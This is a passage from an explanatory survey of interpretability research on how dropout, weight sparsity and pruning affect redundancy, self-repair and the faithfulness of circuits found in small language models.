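A result by Mianjy and colleagues shows how the same pressure can also mix features. Suppose a linear autoencoder has two units and two features, with unit 1 storing feature A with weight 2 and unit 2 storing feature B with weight 1. If the encoding and decoding weights are equal, the dropout penalty is proportional to 2⁴ + 1⁴ = 17. If both units instead store A with weights of magnitude √2 and B with weights of magnitude √½, with signs chosen to keep the network's output unchanged, each unit's squared weights sum to 2.5 and the penalty is proportional to 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. Dropout therefore favors the second arrangement,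 in which both units are polysemantic even though there is no superposition, since there are only two features for two units.

Mianjy and colleagues also prove that dropout removes the weakest directions from a linear network. So dropout produces fewer features there and spreads the remaining ones more evenly, which is compatible with all three sets of results. A sparse autoencoder might not detect the extra copies, because a feature carried by two identical neurons is still a single direction in the layer's activations.

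Removing dropout could therefore both help and hurt interpretability. It might leave fewer copies of each feature, so that ablating a neuron removes more of what that neuron represents, but it might also let more features share the same neurons. The evidence comes from image autoencoders, small MLPs and toy models, so it does not show which effect would be larger in a language model.

### Self-repair in models trained without dropout

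Dropout cannot be the only cause of self-repair, because McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout. It is harder to tell how much dropout adds. Rushing and Nanda tested both GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, and the Pythia models, which were not, but they did not set out to compare the two, and the models also differ in data, architecture and size.

GPT-Neo, an open model available in a size similar to GPT-2 small, provides more evidence. In *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Arora recalled that GPT-Neo was trained without dropout and suggested that dropout caused backup heads. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the GPT-2 circuit study, replied with a small experiment. Conmy gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten, and found four heads in layer 6 that attended like induction heads, to the token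 that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

Ablating one of these heads increased the model's loss, while ablating the other three decreased it. But once the first head was ablated, ablating the other three as well increased the loss, so they had become useful. Conmy's impression was that compensation still occurs without dropout, but less.

The four heads are in the same layer, so none of them can read the others' outputs. The three minor heads therefore could not have detected the loss of the main one and changed their own outputs, as a dormant backup would. Conmy guessed that the model uses their outputs differently when the main head is missing. It may also be that nothing downstream adapts, and the heads are closer to parallel copies than to dormant backups. The four heads together might produce too strong a signal, so that removing a minor one improves the prediction. Without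 the main head, the signal would already be too weak, and removing another head would make the prediction worse.

The claim that compensation is weaker in GPT-Neo is based on an impression rather than a matched measurement. The result also seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads do not self-repair, although they may not have meant a group of overlapping heads in one layer. GPT-Neo is also a poor substitute for a GPT-2 trained without dropout. Arora described it as very unusual for its size and noted that it solves the indirect object task by combining MLP layers.

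A proper test would compare the effects of ablation in two language models that differ only in dropout. No such comparison seems to exist. Liu and colleagues came closest by training BERT models and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) at different dropout rates. They did not ablate any heads or layers, but they released their models, so other researchers could measure direct and total effects without training new ones. Ablating likely copies both together and separately would show whether dropout mainly adds parallel copies or dormant backups. The comparison would need several random seeds, because individual heads can learn different functions in different training runs.

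### How easily the models can be edited

Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of redundancy. If a model stores several independent copies of a fact, changing the fact should be harder, because an edit might miss some of them. They took facts expressed in many phrasings, shuffled the answers within each type of relation, and edited BERT models to give the new answers. Then they tested the edited models on held-out phrasings.

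One editing method, MEND, trains a helper network that turns the gradient for a new fact into a change in the model's weights. After enough pretraining, MEND edits succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout, and the difference was statistically significant across five seeds. The other method, ReFT, adjusts the model's internal activations within a small subspace and leaves the weights unchanged. It worked equally well in models trained with and without dropout.

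Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes knowledge less localized, with multiple independent copies of each fact. The MEND result is consistent with this but is indirect evidence. The models trained without dropout were also better in general, which might have made them easier to edit for other reasons. And if copies were the main obstacle to editing, they might interfere with ReFT as well, but dropout made no difference to ReFT's results. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way ReFT edits separate subspaces, where the distance between stored facts matters less. They chose not to look for the copies with causal probes because earlier work had found that such probes depend heavily on the input and localize knowledge poorly.

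### The cost of leaving dropout out

Removing dropout improves the performance of a model that sees each piece of text only once. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. They were also better at choosing the grammatical sentence in a pair and, after fine-tuning, at answering questions about a passage. They were only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3 but still made learning slower and less stable.

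Early dropout, which stops after the first 35% of training, was also worse than no dropout in these experiments. Earlier work had proposed it as a way to help networks fit their data better.

Dropout protects against overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training data instead of learning patterns that hold for new data. A network that never sees the same text twice has little chance to overfit, so dropout adds noise without much benefit. Large models have mostly been trained on text they see only once. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) lists GPT-3, PaLM, LLaMA, Chinchilla and Gopher among the models with over 10 billion parameters that did not use dropout, and Liu and colleagues describe its removal as the trend for large models.

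Removing dropout is unusual among the proposed changes because newer models are already trained without it. Interpretability researchers do not have to persuade anyone to accept a weaker model, but they also cannot expect much further benefit. The change may matter mainly for choosing which models to study. GPT-2 small is still a common test case for circuits, but it was trained with dropout, so its backup heads may not be representative of those in newer models.

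### Training on repeated data

Dropout still helps when a model trains on the same data many times. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens, repeated 120 times. Without dropout, the loss on held-out text began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 passes. A dropout rate of 0.1 in the MLP layers raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 51.3%. A rate of 0.3 also worked well, but 0.5 was too high.

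The location of the dropout mattered. When Gao and colleagues applied it to attention instead, a rate of 0.1 was enough to stop the held-out loss from rising, but benchmark scores did not improve significantly. This is mildly encouraging for interpretability, because dropout on attention weights could most directly train one head to stand in for another. A developer who needed dropout could restrict it to the MLP layers and might lose little. This would not prevent neurons from duplicating one another, and it might not prevent backup heads either, because a head could learn to make up for missing neurons.

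*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* reports that a model whose dropout began only after about 32,000 steps did about as well as one that used dropout from the beginning. It is unknown whether starting dropout late would create fewer backups. A network that had already learned one mechanism for a task might keep only that mechanism, or it might add copies once dropout began. The same study found that dropout was harder to use effectively in larger models.

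Fine-tuning often repeats data as well. Liu and colleagues used dropout when they fine-tuned their BERT models, including those pretrained without it, because fine-tuning took two or three passes over the data. A model described as trained without dropout may therefore have been fine-tuned with it, so researchers who want to rule out dropout as a cause of self-repair need to check every stage of training.

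Stronger weight decay is an alternative to dropout when training repeats data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, increasing weight decay from its usual value of 0.1 to 0.5 raised the average score to 49.95%, a gain about two-thirds as large as that from MLP dropout. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters on repeated passes over 100 million tokens. They cut the held-out loss from 3.88 to 3.42 by using much stronger weight decay and tuning the learning rate and the number of passes. But stronger weight decay may not be better for ablation, because when a later part of the network reads from two existing copies of a computation, weight decay favors weighting them equally.

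Xu and colleagues improved on this recipe by also training the model to predict text from inputs with randomly hidden tokens. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. This method resembles dropout, but it hides input tokens instead of removing units. It rewards a model for using several clues in the text, so that it can still predict the next word when one clue is missing. That could lead to several pathways for one behavior, each starting from a different clue, but the method doesn't directly reward computing the same thing twice from the same clue.

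Xu and colleagues expect repeated data to become more common because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. If developers respond by bringing back dropout or using much stronger weight decay, future large models could contain more redundancy than current ones. None of these studies of repeated data measured self-repair, so the size of that effect is unknown.

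## Training with most weights set to zero

Weight sparsity directly discourages redundancy, which leaving out dropout does not, because it leaves a network few connections to spare for copies. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which as few as 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. (This is not the Gao team that tested dropout on repeated data.) On simple tasks, the circuits in their models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in comparable dense models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same capability, and the team did not measure self-repair directly.

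### Why a weight budget discourages redundancy

In a dense network, a second copy of a neuron needs no extra connections, because every neuron already connects to every channel (one of the numbers in the residual stream). In a weight-sparse network, a neuron that reads from three channels and writes to two uses five nonzero weights, and an exact copy uses five more. The total number of nonzero weights is fixed, so those five have to come from other computation. Training should keep the copy only if it lowers the loss more than any other use of those weights would.

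Spread representations need more weights for a similar reason. Suppose five neurons use the same concept. They need five weights in total to read it from one channel, but 50 to read the whole signal if it is spread over ten channels, because each neuron then needs ten.

The argument is weaker for dormant backups that do useful work on other text, as GPT-2's backup heads do, because the model needs their weights for that work. A weight budget discourages parts that serve only as backups, but it does not penalize a part for also being able to compensate when another is removed.

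Gao and colleagues keep the same fraction of weights nonzero in every matrix, which also leaves room for backup copies. If one layer needs few weights, its spare ones cannot be moved to a layer that needs more. A backup copy in that layer displaces only other possible uses of the same layer's weights, so including it may barely worsen the network's performance.

### How the models are trained

The models resemble GPT-2, typically with 8 layers and 2,048 channels, and learn to predict Python code written by larger OpenAI models. At each training step, AdamW, a standard optimizer, adjusts every weight, including those at zero. The algorithm then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if one update makes it larger in absolute value than the smallest weight kept. The same rule applies to biases and to the matrices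 that encode tokens and produce logits.

Training starts with a dense model and reduces the number of nonzero weights linearly until training is half finished. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues found it better to continue the reduction until 80% of the way through. They also multiply the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by 1/√(number of nonzero weights), so cutting the number of nonzero weights to a hundredth makes this factor ten times larger. Without this scaling, the gradual reduction brought no benefit.

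Activations are also mildly sparse, with only the largest quarter of values kept wherever a part of the model reads, computes or writes. This improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but stronger activation sparsity eventually made it worse.

Some other choices make the models easier to read. A dense table scores every pair of consecutive tokens, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. Attention heads have only 16 channels each, which seemed to make each head's role clearer. But the models use RMSNorm, whose rescaling can still restore part of a logit lost to an ablation.

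Training for longer did not help interpretability. It lowered the loss but generally led to larger circuits.

### How the circuits are found

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=".

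For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well. A circuit's nodes are very small. Each is a neuron, a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel, or a single channel of an attention head's query, key or value. (A head compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key to determine where to attend, then copies the value from there.) An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

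Every node has a mask that is either on or off for all tokens and all prompts. If the mask is off, the node's output stays fixed at its average over the training text. The search adjusts the masks to minimize

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how strongly the search favors small circuits. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve when it updates the masks. It then varies the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. Before measuring this loss, it also rescales and shifts the circuit's logits, because pruned models are often over- or underconfident. The researchers tuned the search separately for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time.

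The average over general text is a stricter substitute than the one Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2, which still contained the information that the output should be a name. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues also tried taking substitutes from a paired prompt. This made small circuits easier to find but could miss essential parts. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a head that copies the name has the same output in each. Replacing one output with the other changes nothing, so the head looks unnecessary.

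### What "16 times smaller" means

The main comparison is between a sparse model and a dense model with the same loss on general Python code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss. Both models could reach lower task losses with larger circuits.

This shows that the sparse circuits are easier to trace, but it is weaker evidence that they have fewer parts. A dense circuit with ten reading nodes and ten neurons has 100 edges between them. A sparse circuit with the same 20 nodes might have only 15, because most of the weights are zero. The edge count can therefore fall sharply even if the number of copies stays the same.

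In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer trained to classify images, then retrained the rest to recover accuracy. The circuits for individual classes then had about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. The original circuits contained an average of 15% of the network's nodes, and the new ones contained slightly more, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

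Zhang's models had learned their mechanisms before losing any weights, and they were much less sparse than the sparsest language models. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the language-model result and found that the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. The paper also raises doubts about whether the pruned circuits show what the models do. Weight sparsity during training therefore seems to reduce the number of nodes as well, but the figure of 16 applies only to edges.

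### The necessity test

Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuits and left the rest of the network intact. This severely impaired performance on the tasks, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

The necessity test is the closest their experiments come to a test for backups, because it ablates the circuit and leaves any backup outside it free to act. A sufficiency test cannot detect such a backup, because it ablates everything outside the circuit. Suppose that a circuit gives the right token a lead of 2 logits over the only alternative, which corresponds to a loss of 0.13. If a backup restores 1.4 of those logits when the circuit is ablated, the loss rises only to 0.22. If nothing compensates, the model has to guess, and the loss rises to 0.69. A large rise in loss is therefore good evidence against strong backups outside the circuit.

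The test could still miss a weak backup. If the backup restored 0.3 logits, the loss would be 0.55, which also looks like severe damage. The test cannot detect two copies inside the circuit, since it removes them together. It would also miss a backup that reads from one of the circuit's early nodes. For example, if two attention heads rely on the same quote-detecting neuron, ablating the neuron disables both.

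Gao and colleagues did not compare the direct and total effects of single nodes, so it is unknown whether their models show less self-repair than dense ones. This comparison should be easier in a sparse model because it has so few connections. Apart from rescaling, a later part can change in response to a missing head only if it reads, directly or through other parts, from a channel that the head writes to. One could list those parts from the weights alone.

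### The quote-closing circuit

The clearest example is the circuit for closing strings, which Gao and colleagues drew in full with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer, two neurons read the token that opened the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
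2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The final token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.
3. A positive result raises the logit for a double quote, and a negative one raises the logit for a single quote.

The description treats the query as a constant, which is only approximately true. Fixing the query at one value throughout the training text raised the loss about 18% as much as setting it to zero did.

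The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a researcher could inspect the other 32 individually. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that deleting the circuit's few connections makes the model fail. The head's output also has a consistent meaning outside the task. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, although the researchers chose this node as an especially clean example. Gao and colleagues hope that such circuits will eventually be traceable from the weights, without a task to prune on. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the related question of whether single weights have readable meanings.

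### The bracket-counting circuit

A second circuit predicts whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. Channels in the token encoding mark each opening bracket. An attention head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every earlier token, so it outputs the average of this marker over the text so far. The model uses that average to measure nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then promotes the double bracket only when the average is above a threshold.

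This mechanism should fail on long lists, because the average falls as a list gets longer, even if the number of opening brackets stays the same. Suppose the marker is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 on every other token, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in its first 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. If the inner list continues until there are 40 tokens in total, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one list.

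Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full, unpruned model, and the model failed on long nested lists, as predicted. The errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal. Gao and colleagues also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which made the model predict a double bracket.

These tests are stronger evidence than a low task loss because they use the unpruned model and inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. If an independent backup had counted brackets correctly, it might have prevented the errors. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging method, but a different mechanism could have the same weakness.

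### The redundancy that remained

The published description of the bracket circuit is simpler than the circuit that pruning found. In the pruned circuit, an attention head in layer 3 does essentially the same computation as the head in layer 2 and adds its result to the same channel. Gao and colleagues removed the layer-3 head's contribution by hand and scaled up the layer-2 head's contribution to compensate.

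To check that this was safe, they replaced the layer-3 signal with a multiple of the layer-2 signal, plus a constant, and measured the loss on general text. The loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer-3 signal to zero. This suggests that layer 3 mostly repeated layer 2's signal in that channel, but that the model did use the repetition, apparently to amplify the signal. They found something similar at the end of the circuit, where a final MLP layer mostly strengthened an existing signal, and they could replace that layer by rescaling one channel.

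A tight weight budget did not eliminate parallel copies. One reason may be that each matrix had its own budget, so a copy in layer 3 used none of the weights allotted to layer 2. Another may be weight decay, which AdamW applied throughout training and which can favor equal copies. Gao and colleagues did not test either explanation. They warn that merging similar parts by hand can hide superposition, because two nodes that look alike on one task may do different things on other tasks.

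The merging also makes the circuit look smaller than it is. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the 11 attention channels and 48 neurons left out of the description have another 1,217.

Some concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. The researchers could only partly explain how the model does the set-or-string task. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. These two heads use seven channels with 100 connections to the rest of the network.

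Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may be efficient, in which case more sparsity would not remove it. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow for each concept to have its own node. The models have thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders can have millions of units.

### How width changes the trade-off

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss on general text. Gao and colleagues could reduce both circuit size and loss by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

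Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs with 10,000 nonzero weights, so each output has 10 connections on average. With 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, the same 10,000 weights give each output an average of 5 connections. The wider model can do everything the narrower one can, because it can leave the extra units unused. It can also divide one unit's work among several units, each with fewer connections. The extra units therefore reduce the need for superposition, while the fixed number of weights limits how many copies of a computation the model can have.

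### What weight sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Part of the reason is that modern chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units but only about 60 trillion on its other units. The slower units can skip the zeros, but using them was worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. The researchers argue that even specialized chips could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because sending each weight to its own destination takes extra wiring.

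Training also takes compute and memory that do not shrink with the number of nonzero weights. The optimizer calculates a gradient for every weight, including those at zero, and stores running averages for all of them. The model is also dense when training begins. Widening the model, which is the best way to improve the trade-off, therefore takes more compute and memory even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same.

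Many neurons also become dead, meaning they never activate. To reduce their number, the algorithm leaves every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights. This rule made the loss worse, and Gao and colleagues were unsure whether they would use it again. It may also preserve irrelevant neurons that would otherwise disappear.

The researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They eventually want to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but do not expect sparse training ever to produce frontier models. They did not report whether sparse models are less robust to damage or unusual inputs. Sparse models might be less robust, because the redundancy that complicates ablation could also protect a network when a part fails.

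### Bridges to an existing dense model

Developers will keep using dense models, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

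The training adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary loss. The first penalizes errors in translating activations between the dense and sparse models. The second runs the dense model up to some layer, translates its activations, and finishes the run in the sparse model. It penalizes any difference between the resulting prediction and the dense model's. The third does the same, but starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Ideally, every mixture of dense and sparse layers would give the right prediction, but two eight-layer models can be mixed in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so the training uses only mixtures that switch between models once.

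The researchers used bridges to edit a four-layer dense model. They chose a meaningful channel in the sparse model, calculated the difference in its activation between two prompts, and used the bridge to convert that difference into a change in the dense model's activations. In the first test, the channel encoded the type of quotation mark, and the prompt contained a double-quoted string. Moving the channel toward its single-quote value steeply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

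In the second test, the channel indicated whether the current line began with a word such as "while" or "if", and so should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Changing the channel toward its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker, possibly because the edit changed only part of the dense model's representation.

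These edits show that the sparse model can help locate information that the dense model uses, but the two models may compute that information differently, and the bridges may omit the dense model's backups. None of the loss terms involves ablation, so training does not push the sparse model to reproduce mechanisms that matter only after ablation. A sparse circuit could therefore accurately describe the intact dense model but mispredict the effects of ablating part of it.

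Evidence is mixed on whether sparse and dense models work alike. Gao and colleagues found that both kinds have trouble with largely the same tokens. But Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found little overlap between the circuits in sparse and dense models. They used the same training recipe, at 25 to 90% sparsity, for 416-million-weight models that predict steps in simple computer-checked proofs. When they compared groups of connections in a dense model and a 75% sparse one, the overlap was sometimes close to chance. It looked much higher when they compared sets of attention heads, but much of this overlap depended on how they broke ties between equally scored heads.

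### Cheaper ways to get sparse connections

Several groups have tried to make trained models sparse instead of training sparse ones from the start. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, leave the weights dense and restrict which tokens attend to which. They give each link between two tokens an on/off gate, then fine-tune the model to use as few links as possible while keeping its loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links, and OLMo, which has 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. OLMo's target loss was 2.29, compared with a loss of 2.25 before fine-tuning. The resulting circuits needed up to 4 times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges.

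Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in attention is redundant. Their result shows that a model can learn to work without most of its attention links, but the removed links were not necessarily backups, because fine-tuning may have moved their computation to other parts of the model.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each dense weight matrix W with a product of two sparse ones:

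W ≈ A · B

A row of new units sits between A and B. Each unit reads from the few inputs that A specifies and writes to the few outputs that B specifies, so researchers can ablate it like a neuron. An algorithm chooses the nonzero entries of A and B so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on a small sample of text.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. They also trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million, and it reached 3.45. The factorized model needed 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting GPT-2's original training text, while the weight-sparse model needed 2.9 billion. The method also worked on a model with 27 billion parameters, but there they replaced only one matrix.

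The factorization takes little compute, but it approximates the dense model's matrices, so it is likely to preserve any backup heads they contain. It makes the existing computation easier to divide into parts, whereas sparse training pushes the network toward a different computation.

Yet in this comparison, the weight-sparse model, which was trained from scratch, did worse on necessity. Yan and colleagues ablated each model's circuits for four tasks and measured how far the right answer's lead fell. It fell on all four tasks in the factorized model, but hardly changed or even grew in the weight-sparse model on two of them, indirect object identification and completing a function's documentation. Strong backups outside the circuit would produce this result, but so would a circuit made of the wrong units. Yan and colleagues ranked units by an estimate of their individual effects, and Gao and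 colleagues had found that such rankings give much larger circuits than learned masks do. Also, only about 68% of the weight-sparse model's weights were zero, and its activations had no limit. At that level of sparsity, each unit still has hundreds of connections, so the pressure against copies is much weaker than in a model that keeps 1 weight in 1,000.

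## Whether circuits found in weight-sparse models are faithful

A circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. To find a small circuit, Gao and colleagues search a very large number of ablations for one that leaves few nodes and a low task loss. Some of the ablated models may get the right answers in a way that the intact model does not. Jacob Drori replicated their work in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026) and found several such cases.

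### The replication

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on SimpleStories, a dataset of simple English stories. One was dense, with 128 residual channels and 1.4 million weights. The three sparse models had 1,024, 3,072 and 4,096 channels, and kept 1/64, 1/200 and 1/500 of their weights, which left them with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights each. Drori then pruned the models on three tasks:

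- Pronoun matching: "when leo ran to the beach," should continue with "he".
- A simplified indirect object task: "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" should continue with "her", to match the first name.
- Question marks: the model chooses between a period and a question mark at the end of a short sentence.

On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, not edges. The models differed in their number of nonzero weights, and Drori did not intend the comparison to be precise.

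The circuits also looked interpretable. In the indirect object circuit, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. It copies information about that name's gender to the last token, and a female name lowers the logit for "him". But Drori derived this explanation from the pruned model's activations, and the full model does not always work the same way.

### Circuits that differ from the model

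Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, since "when leo went to the woods, is" is nonsense. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few. Someone who saw only the 30-node circuit could conclude that the model had learned the rule.

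Another circuit left out an important part of the model's mechanism. On the ordinary pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit used the same head but contained none of its query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit could still do the task because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. If a male name gives a signal of −1 and seven other tokens give 0, the average is −0.125, which is weaker but has the right sign. Drori says this mechanism was not available to the full model.

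Some nodes have a different meaning after pruning. In the indirect object task, one node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. This could happen if the node adds 1 for any name and subtracts 1 for a female name. In the full model, it would then be 1 for "Leo" and 0 for "Rita". If pruning removed the "any name" input, it would be 0 for "Leo" and −1 for "Rita". This change is fairly harmless because the difference between the two names is still 1.

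Two other nodes cannot be doing the same job in the full model as in the circuit. One indicates the first name's gender at the last token of the pruned model, but in the full model its value there does not depend on the first name. The other separates questions from statements only after pruning.

Finally, pruning often found the wrong rule. In the indirect object prompts that Drori used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The 3,072-channel model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly match the first name.

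Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. The choice of prompts partly explains this, since nothing in them distinguished the rules. But researchers usually don't know in advance which alternative rules their prompts allow, and here the same model and settings produced circuits that behaved in opposite ways.

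### How the choice of ablations can create a circuit

Pruning can create a mechanism that the full model lacks, even though it changes no weights, by removing parts that cancel each other. Suppose that 1,000 nodes each have a small accidental effect on the logit for "when". Replacing a male name with a female one makes 500 of them raise the logit by 0.1 each and the other 500 lower it by 0.1 each. These effects cancel in the full model, so the name's gender doesn't change the logit. If the search keeps 30 of the nodes that raise the logit and ablates all the others, a female name raises it by 3, and the circuit follows a nonsense rule that the full model does not.

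The choice between zero and mean ablation makes no difference in this example, because both replace a node's output with a constant, which cannot depend on the name. The circuit is possible because the search can use the task loss to select which effects to remove.

LayerNorm can also make a spread representation look like a compact circuit, because it enlarges whatever remains after an ablation. Suppose that 50 nodes each write 0.2 in the direction of the right token. Their total is 10, and if LayerNorm divides the stream by 5, the token's logit is 2. Five of these nodes write a total of 1, which would give a logit of only 0.2 with the same divisor. But ablating most of the model also shrinks the stream, and if the divisor falls to 0.5, the five nodes produce a logit of 2 by themselves. They then look like the whole circuit, which is the error that researchers hope sparse training will prevent.

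Drori found that the final residual stream was indeed smaller in magnitude in the pruned models. To keep normalization from scaling it up, Drori reused the divisors from a run of the full model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same task loss, so rescaling had made them look too small.

Freezing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. The circuits generalized better to same-gender prompts in the 3,072-channel model but worse in the 1,024-channel model. Drori tuned the search once for each model and task and reused those settings in all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference.

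### What this says about sparse training

Drori notes that the results show the pruning method is flawed but provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is a promising direction. A sparse model could have clean mechanisms that this method fails to find.

The results also may not apply equally to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori used zero ablation while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori switched from mean to zero ablation early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have left about 100 nodes in the circuit for pronoun matching, a lot for such a simple task. One commenter on the post was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Gao and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on pruning, since their bracket circuit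 correctly predicted errors that the full model made on long lists.

Drori tried to measure faithfulness by ablating each node of the full model separately, ranking the nodes by the damage, and checking how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits Drori examined did poorly on this measure. But many of the top nodes missing from the circuits were active on most inputs and had no clear meaning. They may just keep activations in their normal range, as a constant would. So ablating nodes one at a time can give a high rank to nodes that have little to do with the task. It can also overlook nodes that have backups.

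Drori suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the sixteenfold difference in edges is evidence about the smallest circuits that can do a task, and only indirect evidence about how the models do it.

### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

Another commenter, who works on splitting a model's weights into meaningful parts, had seen the same problem and proposed a stricter test. Ordinary pruning ablates all the discarded nodes together. In the proposed version, an adversary (a second optimization process) chooses which of the discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave on, so as to make the loss as high as possible:

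worst-case loss = maximum of loss(m), where mᵢ = 1 for every kept node and 0 ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1 for every discarded node

A value of 1 leaves a node fully on, and 0 ablates it. If the discarded nodes are irrelevant, no setting of m should do much harm. The nonsense circuit in the example fails because the adversary turns the 500 opposing nodes back on, so a female name changes the logit for "when" by 3 − 50 = −47. Keeping more nodes doesn't help, because even all 500 helpful nodes can only cancel the 500 opposing ones.

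The same arithmetic shows why the adversary needs limits. If a genuine circuit gives the right pronoun a lead of 5 logits, an adversary could reverse that lead by turning on only the irrelevant nodes that happen to reduce it. The commenter's team makes the adversary use the same setting for every input in a batch, so accidental effects that vary from prompt to prompt mostly cancel.

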